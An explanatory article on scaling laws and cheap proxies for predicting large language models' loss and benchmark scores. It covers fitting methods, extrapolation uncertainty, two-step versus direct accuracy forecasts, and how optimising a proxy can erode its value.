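# How well cheap small-scale measurements predict much larger AI models, and what optimisation does to the prediction

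## What a cheap proxy is and what it is asked to predict

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Training one at the largest scale costs so much that developers rarely do it, and they have to settle most of their choices before the run starts. They base those choices on cheaper measurements: models small enough to train many times, unfinished versions of a large model, and tests that are easier to run than the ones that matter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, describes the run that produces a named model as the last step of a long exploration, after experiments at various scales have shown which ideas work. How much developers can learn from those experiments about the expensive model depends a good deal on what they want to know.

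### The vocabulary of training

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, in small steps so that it predicts the text better. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with a billion parameters now counts as small. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

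A later stage, post-training, relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn at this stage.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. For pretraining, a standard approximation is

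C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, a comparison of 25 pretraining datasets, use this formula, which they take from work that Kaplan led in 2020. It leaves out everything about a run except its size and the amount of text.

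Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model reading from the left gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.54, is the loss on this sentence. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 4.6, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among 4.6 tokens each time.

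Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. It is closer to what people want from a model than loss is, but it is coarse because each answer counts as either right or wrong.

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer fixes before a run. They include the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters), the batch size (how much text goes into each adjustment) and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). Good values change with scale. Magnusson and colleagues train their 1-billion-parameter model with half the learning rate of their 150-million-parameter model (0.0021 rather than 0.0042) and a larger batch (704 sequences of text rather than 192). A small run therefore differs from the large one in more than size, even when the developer intends it as a scaled-down copy. A recipe is the full set of choices for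 a run: data, architecture, optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) and hyperparameters.

### Three ways to make a measurement cheap

A proxy is a cheap measurement that a developer uses in place of an expensive one. The target is the outcome the proxy is meant to predict, usually the performance of a much larger trained model.

The target must be defined as carefully as the proxy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that researchers usually compare datasets by training a small model on each with identical hyperparameters, for fairness. The team that trains the large model then tunes the hyperparameters to whichever dataset it receives, so it wants the dataset with the lowest loss after tuning. The small runs measure the loss at a single preset hyperparameter setting, which can favour a different dataset.

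The most common way to save money is to train a smaller model, usually on fewer tokens. This lets a developer try a whole recipe from start to finish many times. However, any effect that depends on size may be missing or different in the smaller model.

Another way to save money is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters from partway through training. The model has its full size but has seen only part of its text. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle isn't equivalent to a finished run on the same amount of text. Magnusson and colleagues therefore fit their curves of loss against compute only to finished runs, because a formula that also covered the checkpoints would need extra terms for the learning-rate schedule.

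A proxy can also replace the target test with an easier metric, which can be measured on the same model. This helps when the test is expensive or when it is so hard that every small model fails it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) mentions evaluations that need human experts, code execution or an outside experiment. To see how an easier metric helps with a hard test, suppose one small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 10% and its favourite wrong answer 30%, while a slightly better model gives them 20% and 30%. Both models get the question wrong, but the probability of the right answer has doubled, and a developer who records that probability can see the improvement. Patel and colleagues extend this idea by running a model over an expert's written solution and measuring how well it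 predicts each step, so the model doesn't have to solve anything itself. They apply this to 18 finished models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the saving comes only from the metric and not from using smaller models.

Loss is itself an easier metric used in place of capability, and recent figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show one way it can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly compares o3 with the older GPT-4o. Their pretraining losses were about equal but their scores were 22 points apart, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a stage that pretraining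 loss does not cover. Kaplan still regards loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is a narrower target than the strength of the finished product.

In practice, experimenters combine these shortcuts. They may train a small model, stop early and record answer probabilities to predict the accuracy of a large, fully trained model. If the prediction is wrong, any of the three substitutions could be the cause, and each needs a different fix.

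### Level, order and best choice

"Predict" can mean at least three things here, and a proxy that does well at one may do badly at another.

Forecasting a level means predicting the score the large model will get. Prediction error is how far the forecast is from the actual score, in points or as a percentage of the actual score. A developer needs this forecast to decide whether a run is worth its price, or to judge whether the model is likely to cross some threshold of ability.

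Ordering options means predicting which of them would do better at target scale, without predicting how well each would do. Magnusson and colleagues measure how well a proxy does this by decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of options in which the one with the better proxy result is also better at target scale. Guessing gives about 50%.

The two measures can disagree completely. For example, suppose three recipes, A, B and C, would give a large model accuracies of 60, 61 and 62. One proxy is the raw accuracy of a small model, and the other is a forecast from a curve fitted to several small models.

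| Recipe | Large model's accuracy | Small model's accuracy | Forecast from a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 31 | 61.6 |
| B | 61 | 33 | 61.1 |
| C | 62 | 36 | 60.7 |
| Average prediction error | | 27.7 points | 1.0 point |
| Decision accuracy | | 3 of 3 pairs | 0 of 3 pairs |

The small model's accuracy is useless as a forecast, but it puts the recipes in exactly the right order. The fitted curve is off by only one point on average, yet it reverses the order. A one-point error is small enough for budgeting a training run but too large for choosing among recipes that differ by one point. Judging whether a prediction is accurate enough to choose between options therefore requires knowing how far apart they are, as well as the size of the error.

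Finding the best option after a search is a different task again. The developer keeps one winner and discards the rest, so only the top of the ranking matters, while decision accuracy weighs all pairs equally. With 25 options there are 300 pairs. If a proxy ranked the best option fifth and made no other mistake, it would get 296 pairs right, a decision accuracy of almost 99%, but the developer would still pick the wrong option. If it instead reversed the order of the five best options, it would get only ten pairs wrong and score 97%, but the developer would pick the fifth-best option.

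This may not matter much if the top five options are nearly equal. A fairer measure of a search is the shortfall, which is the target score of the best available option minus that of the option the search picked. Measuring the shortfall requires large runs of the options the developer rejected, but the developer used the proxy to avoid those runs.

### How wide the gap can be

The compute gap is the training compute of the target divided by that of the proxy. Two of the model sizes in *DataDecide* make a convenient example. A model of 150 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens costs

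6 × 150 million × 15 billion = 1.35 × 10¹⁹ operations,

and a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens costs

6 × 1 billion × 100 billion = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

The larger model takes about 44 times as much compute to train as the smaller one. Both train on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one has 6.7 times the parameters and 6.7 times the text, and the two factors multiply. These figures use the rounded parameter counts in the models' names. With the exact counts, 151.9 million and 1.18 billion, the compute ratio is 52. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute.

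Frontier runs use far more compute. As of 2026, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 830,000 times the compute of the billion-parameter run above and about 37 million times that of the smaller one.

Some leading models are smaller than that. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The companies publish few exact numbers. Still, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about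 170,000 times as much computation as the billion-parameter one.

A frontier developer can use larger proxies than those in published studies. If it used 1% of the compute of a Grok 4-sized run on a pilot, the gap would be only a factor of 100. The pilot would still take 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 8,000 times as many as the larger *DataDecide* run, so the developer could not run many of them. Most of the open evidence on proxies therefore covers gaps that are moderate in ratio, between runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

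The gap between a small model and the large models it is used to predict also grows over time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a 44-fold gap in compute develops in less than two and a half years if a developer keeps using the same small model.

### Optimisation pressure

So far, proxies have only been used to assess options given in advance. Developers also use them to search for better options. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone selects or alters options to raise the proxy score. Comparing two existing datasets applies very little pressure, keeping the best of 25 applies more, and keeping the best of ten thousand applies a great deal. The pressure is higher still when a procedure repeatedly rewrites the options and keeps whichever versions score better.

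Suppose a researcher trains small and large models on a few dozen ordinary datasets and finds that the small models' quiz scores closely track the large models' general ability. Educational text, for example, improves both. Another researcher then searches thousands of datasets for the one that gives a small model the highest quiz score, and the top dataset consists mostly of text laid out like quiz questions. It raises the small model's score but does little for the large model's general ability. The original correlation was real, but it was measured on datasets that nobody had chosen for their quiz scores, and few if any of them were full of quizzes. A dataset can also come top in a search because measurement error happened to raise its score, a tendency known as the optimizer's curse.

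The same point matters in a current policy dispute. Pachocki proposes that AI developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心, Kaplan objects that developers could make their loss look worse than necessary, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without harming the model that reinforcement learning produces. They would give up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also call the measure gameable and say that one could surely build extremely capable models that never use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly.

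Developers here would have an incentive to make the loss worse rather than better, but this is still the familiar problem of optimising a proxy. Loss has tracked capability across past models whose developers had every reason to lower it. Pachocki's limits are still a proposal, so the objection rests on incentives, not on anything a company has done yet.

Several questions follow. How accurately can we forecast the loss of a model trained with thousands or millions of times more compute than the ones we measured, and how much can we infer from a correct forecast about what the model can do? Across a large compute gap, can we predict the ranking of a set of options better than their individual scores, and what makes the ranking reverse? When a developer keeps the option with the best proxy score, how much of its lead is real? Is there a point past which further search makes performance on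 the target worse? And if AI research comes to consist largely of searching over small models, how often would researchers have to train a large one?

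## Forecasting the loss of a large model from small ones

A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, its training text or its compute. A developer fits the formula to runs that have already finished and then uses it to estimate the loss of a run that would cost far more. Most researchers use the form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022, in the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

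L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before. The fit determines E, A, B, a and b.

E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model would have it, because many words can follow a phrase like "I really like" and the model can only give each one a probability. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having a finite amount of text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), which applies the same formula to chemistry, also attributes the effect of a finite number of training steps to B/D^b. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.3, using a hundred times as many parameters reduces A/N^a to about a quarter of its value.

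A formula in compute alone follows from this one. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can buy a larger model only by giving it less text. The loss is lowest at the point where shifting a little compute either way gains nothing, which is where

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Solving this together with the budget gives N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and D proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). Putting those back into the first formula leaves

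L(C) = E + K/C^g, with g = ab/(a+b)

where K is another constant. If a and b are both 0.3, then g is 0.15, and a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that scale can remove. This shorter formula describes only runs that divide their compute in the best proportion.

### How researchers fit the curve

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard fitting procedure, which also goes back to Hoffmann's team. The procedure searches for the five numbers that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss as close as possible to the logarithm of the measured loss across all the runs. Because it compares logarithms, it penalises percentage errors. The penalty grows with the square of an error up to about 0.1% and only in proportion to it beyond that, which limits how far a single bad run can shift the curve. An ordinary downhill search can get stuck in a poor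 solution, so the original procedure runs one from each of 4,500 initial guesses and keeps the best result.

The fit also depends on which runs go into it. Many studies train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. If a and b are nearly equal, as they often are in practice, the formula then collapses to roughly

L ≈ E + (A + B/k^a)/N^a

and the runs reveal only the sum in the bracket. Any division of that sum between A and B fits about equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this design makes the fit inherently unstable. The curve may still work for a larger model trained at the same ratio, but it is a poor guide to one trained at a different ratio, and developers often give a model extra text so that they can keep it small and cheap to run.

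*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* draws on more than 1,000 fitted scaling laws. Its forecasts were generally most accurate when the small models were close in size to the target. Several small runs sometimes gave a better forecast than one larger run, because runs that differ only in their random starting point can end at noticeably different losses. Adding checkpoints from partway through training improved the forecasts substantially, although Magnusson and colleagues left theirs out.

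Using the curve far beyond the fitted runs depends on several assumptions. The data has to stay the same, and the large run's hyperparameters have to be about as good for its size as the small runs' were for theirs. The formula also has to keep its shape. It adds the two penalties separately, which implies that extra parameters help by the same amount however much text there is. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models to develop a refined law, Farseer, which adds a term for the interaction between size and data. Hoffmann's formula also cannot represent overfitting, where a model too large for its text memorises it and gets worse on new text.

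### Forecasts that came true

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the one-variable formula to models trained with the same methods on at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made its forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, a large body of text that was not in the training set. According to the report, the forecast was highly accurate, and a chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted line. The report doesn't give the error as a number, and OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot calculate the error.

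OpenAI also forecast a coding score from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of small programming problems in Python, and the formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α/C^k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. This version has no constant like E, so it implies that pass rates approach 100% with enough compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult smaller models had found them. A very low pass rate is hard or impossible to estimate, since a small model may fail every attempt. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It was nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

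The report also describes a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome, larger models had been scoring worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A thousandfold gap in compute is large for a forecast of pass rates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests such forecasts on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using only checkpoints trained with less compute. On the one benchmark tested, the forecasts were useful when the available checkpoints came within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When all the checkpoints had less compute than that, the error grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable. Forecasting pass rates also raises the problem of how loss relates to ability, which the next section covers.

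The Marin Community, which trains language models in the open, built a family of models called Delphi to test a scaling law. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens with a budget of 10²³ operations. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the information page for one of the smaller models, states that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run.

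The Delphi team fixed in advance a single rule that turns any compute budget into a full model configuration. Part of the rule scales the learning rate in proportion to D^−0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. Going from the reference run of 2.5 billion tokens to 600 billion cuts the learning rate about fivefold, before any other adjustment. The team also chose an optimiser that needs no weight decay, which left one fewer setting to get wrong.

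*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the same family. The forecasts could use 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. They were tested on seven larger runs: three at 10²¹, three at 10²² and the one at 10²³, which is 333 times the largest fitted budget. The Delphi team's own forecast had an average error of 0.018 on the seven runs, compared with 0.149 for a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula to the smaller runs. The method with the lowest average error, 0.009, used a machine-learning model to correct the plain formula, but it was off by 0.032 on the largest run.

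Those small errors in loss correspond to large errors in compute because the curve is so flat. If the removable part of the loss is 0.5 and the exponent g is 0.15, forecasting a loss that is 0.018 too high is like underestimating the run's compute by a factor of 1.3. An error of 0.149 is like underestimating it by a factor of almost six.

The method has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits Hoffmann's formula to models of particle jets, the sprays of debris from high-energy collisions. The fit used 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, taking the best run for each from several learning rates and random seeds. The fitted formula then predicted the losses of five later models, one with more than a hundred times the largest compute budget in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

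### Opposite advice from small runs

The two most influential scaling studies of language models disagreed about how to divide a growing training budget between parameters and data, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In 2020 Kaplan's team concluded that parameters should increase much faster than data. Two years later Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then developers had trained several large models, including GPT-3, on too little text for their size.

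Kaplan and Hoffmann differed over how fast the best model size grows with compute, and a modest difference in that growth rate leads to very different model sizes over a long extrapolation. Suppose one study finds that the best parameter count N grows as C^0.7, where C is compute, and another finds that it grows as C^0.5. With 10,000 times the compute, the first result implies using about 630 times the parameters and 16 times the text, and the second implies using 100 times as much of each.

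In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to choices of method, including whether to count embedding parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately at each scale. That year, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song also attributed the problem to the small models, where such choices matter most.

The embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, shows why. The smallest model in Lourie and colleagues' own experiments has rows of 64 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,536, so its table has 3.2 million entries, while the rest of the model counts as only 3.5 million parameters. In their largest model, the table has 52 million entries and the rest counts as 270 million. Including the table therefore raises the parameter count of the smallest model by 93% but that of the largest by only 19%. This moves the small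 end of the curve much further than the large end, which changes the slope.

Warm-up, the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of a run, can have a similar effect. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one, so small models trained in short runs perform worse than they could.

Margaret Li and colleagues later surveyed published scaling laws. They found many hard to reproduce and concluded that those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. A developer who accepted that conclusion would have to train much larger proxy models.

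### Tuning the small models

Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University argue that very small models do follow a scaling law, and that researchers miss it because they tune those models too little. They fitted their law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of 67 and 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the final test models had eight times the parameters and text of the largest fitted models and used 64 times the compute.

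At each model size, they drew training configurations at random, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay, warm-up length and three other technical settings. The learning rate ranged over a factor of 10,000. They ran more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the two middle sizes and 64 at the largest. The law describes the lowest loss achievable at a given size, so they fitted it to the best run at each size and amount of text.

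They then repeated the fit as if they had searched less:

| Configurations tried at each size | What the fit showed |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Still no law they could estimate reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared at all. Six ways of counting parameters each gave a reasonable one. Loss changes little near the best division of compute between parameters and text, so a law can forecast the loss well and still put that division in the wrong place. This result is therefore compatible with what Porian's team found about the advice on model size. Some choices made the forecast much more accurate. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and amount of text halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by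 98%.

Small models need more searching than large ones because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss (bits per character is loss rescaled so that it doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens). At 134 million parameters, the share was 28.1%. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of including a good configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. If a researcher makes only a few tries at every size, the small models will tend to fall further short of their best loss than the large ones, so the points will no longer lie on one curve.

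The study also estimates the effective number of hyperparameters near the best setting. This can be much lower than the number a developer sets, because some hyperparameters barely affect the loss there and others can offset one another. The effective number fell towards one as models grew. In theory, the expected shortfall from the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random tries and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many tries when γ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many when γ is 1.

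A thorough search at these sizes takes relatively little compute. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend searching thoroughly with small models and carrying the result over to larger sizes where the exact settings matter less.

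Their evidence supports small-scale laws across a 64-fold gap in compute, for one dataset and one family of architectures. This extrapolates much less far than the Delphi forecast, though their models used thousands of times less compute than Delphi's largest. They also limit their advice to research that changes the model but not the data, because changing the data alters what a given loss implies about ability.

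### Why the irreducible loss dominates long forecasts

Even with well-tuned runs, several different curves can pass close to the same points. Take two scaling laws, with compute measured in units of the smallest run:

| Compute C | L = 1.7 + C^−0.10 | L = 2.0 + 0.7 × C^−0.163 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.494 | 2.481 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.331 | 2.330 | 0.001 |
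| 10,000 | 2.098 | 2.156 | 0.058 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.951 | 2.074 | 0.122 |

At 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, the losses predicted by the two laws differ by at most about 0.013. If repeated runs vary by about that much, a developer with runs only at those sizes can't tell which law is right. At a million units, the forecasts are 0.122 apart. The second law needs all million units to reach a loss of 2.074, which the first reaches with about 19,000. The first also passes 2.0 at about 170,000 units, a loss the second never reaches with any amount of compute.

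The irreducible losses (E) of the two laws, 1.7 and 2.0, differ by 0.3. Within the range of the data, the removable parts of the loss offset this difference. At C = 100 they are 0.631 for the first law and 0.330 for the second, so the two laws predict almost the same loss. Both removable parts shrink as compute grows, and so does the difference between them. At a million units they are 0.251 and 0.074, which offsets only 0.178 of the 0.3 and leaves the 0.122 in the table. With unlimited compute, the forecasts would differ by the full 0.3. The farther a developer extrapolates, the more the forecast depends on E, but small runs provide little information about E because their losses are still falling steeply.

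Lourie and colleagues found this in their own data when they fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, and their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. More careful tuning doesn't remove this limit. The estimates become reliable only when the data include runs large enough for the curve to have begun levelling off. In the table, a run at 10,000 units would separate the two laws easily, but it would take a hundred times as much compute as the developer's largest run.

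Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the ambiguity on four published sets of runs, including one from Held and colleagues, who built Delphi. They first applied the standard fitting procedure with about 3,000 starting guesses. They then searched for other curves that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the largest training budget. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

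Part of that range comes from imperfect searching, since the standard fits missed the best possible score by 2% to 180%. Better searching doesn't solve the whole problem, because on artificial data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, whose compute estimates differed by a factor of almost 75. They propose reporting the full range of forecasts from all near-best fits, and give an algorithm that computes guaranteed bounds on that range.

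Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when a forecast goes beyond the compute range of the data. These intervals assume that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve, and both assumptions regularly fail in extrapolation.

Even so, the Delphi forecast was accurate across a roughly 300-fold gap, though this is one result from a recipe designed to scale predictably. Many curves can fit such data about equally well, so the forecast's accuracy probably depended a lot on the team's choices about the recipe and the fit. Another team with a less regular recipe shouldn't expect the same 0.2% error.

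Comparing two methods by their extrapolated losses is riskier still, because each forecast has its own uncertain E. Lourie and colleagues show this with a design question that took the field nearly three years to settle, namely where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. The original design put them after each block's output rejoins the main stream of the network (post-norm), while later designs put them before the block (pre-norm), which is now the usual practice.

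They tested post-norm with 511 configurations at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, and pre-norm with 128 at each size. By their figures, the whole experiment took about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters. They fitted the laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Post-norm was harder to tune throughout, as its good configurations were rarer and became common more slowly as the models grew. For both designs, models with equal loss had similar scores on several simple benchmarks, so loss was a fair basis for comparison.

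Pre-norm had the lower loss over the sizes Lourie and colleagues tested, but the long-range forecast depended on how they treated the irreducible loss, E. When each design had its own E, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm came out ahead at some larger scale, whereas pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared one value. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the data, where the fits are most reliable. They knew the accepted answer beforehand, so this is a weaker test than a blind prediction. But a developer who had only extended the two separate curves and picked the lower one would have chosen post-norm.

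Some researchers deliberately use the end point of the curve. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues study how to train when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They hold the text fixed, fit a power law in the number of parameters, and rank training recipes by the loss the curve would approach for an infinitely large model. This limit differs from E because it includes the penalty for finite text, but it is also the constant term in a fitted curve, so the ranking is only as reliable as the evidence that the curves have started to flatten.

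## From loss to what a model can do

A developer who has correctly forecast a model's loss still has to forecast separately whether the model will pass an exam or fix a bug. Researchers disagree about how well this second forecast works, partly because they have tried it on different tests and over very different gaps in compute between the small models and the larger ones.

### Forecasting in two steps

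The most common method predicts a loss from the size of the run and then converts the loss into a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, measure the loss on the test itself. For each multiple-choice question, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and divide it by the answer's length in bytes. They fit Hoffmann's formula to this task loss, and then convert the task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

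accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the top score, M is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is flat at both ends because weak models guess and strong ones get nearly everything right.

Suppose a test has four options per question, so that b is 25% and a is 75%, and suppose k is 10 and M is 1. If the forecast of the loss is 0.05 too high, the error in accuracy depends on where the model sits on the curve:

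| Actual loss | Actual accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 25.5% | 25.3% | 0.2 points |
| 1.00 | 62.5% | 53.3% | 9.2 points |
| 0.50 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 0.3 points |

The values of k and M also have to be estimated from small models. If those models all still perform at chance, their scores contain almost no information about where the climb starts or how steep it will be.

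Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small "ladder" models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. Its largest run took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as that run, respectively.

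On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the forecasts were 48.4% and 51.3%, and the models scored 49.0% and 51.6%. Forecasts for three other tests were within about two points. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast for the larger model was 52.7% and it scored 63.8%. The predicted loss was 9.4% too high, which lowered the forecast, and the curve from loss to accuracy would have given an accuracy 5.5% too low even with the correct loss. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss for the same model was off by about twice as much, 18.5%, yet the predicted accuracy was off by only 4.7%. Over all eight tests, the average error was about four points.

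Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models' scores did not rise steadily with scale, so the average covers tests that already looked predictable. They also found that the conversion from loss to accuracy tended to be worse for the large models when the task loss of the largest ladder model fluctuated a lot over its last ten checkpoints. A developer can check this before training the large models. Using a smaller ladder made the forecasts less accurate. With the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the MMLU forecast for that model was off by 1.3% of its score. With a ladder that used 0.1%, the error was about 12%.

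The choice of loss for the intermediate step is also open. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on ordinary web text, the ARC-Challenge prediction error for the smaller target model fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the MMLU error rose from 1.3% to 2.2%.

### Forecasting accuracy directly

A forecaster can also skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit test scores to training compute with

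−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and A and α come from the fit. It closely resembles the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding score. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A model family that starts at 0.01% would then go to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with each tenfold increase. The formula produces an S-shaped curve without any loss in it.

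The team at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, or 4.7% of the actual score. The relative error was larger on school mathematics problems (9.7%) and on one of the two programming tests (13.4%).

Krajewski and colleagues also ran two-step forecasts on their own models. The average relative error was 6.4% with an S-shaped conversion from loss to accuracy and 6.7% with a straight line, compared with 2.0% for the direct formula. They attribute the difference to errors that compound across the two steps, as happened on ARC-Challenge in the OLMo forecasts. The direct formula's error was 4.7% in their main results, so the size of its advantage is less certain than the advantage itself.

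Bhagia and colleagues also tried a one-step formula, and it did worse than two steps on four of their eight tests. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Apple formula had the much easier task of predicting over a short distance at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. It is also simpler, with two numbers to fit from several dozen finished runs, while Bhagia and colleagues' one-step formula had seven to fit from 16. Krajewski and colleagues held the ratio at 20 throughout their main tests, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter target trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, and none of their ladder models had more than 200.

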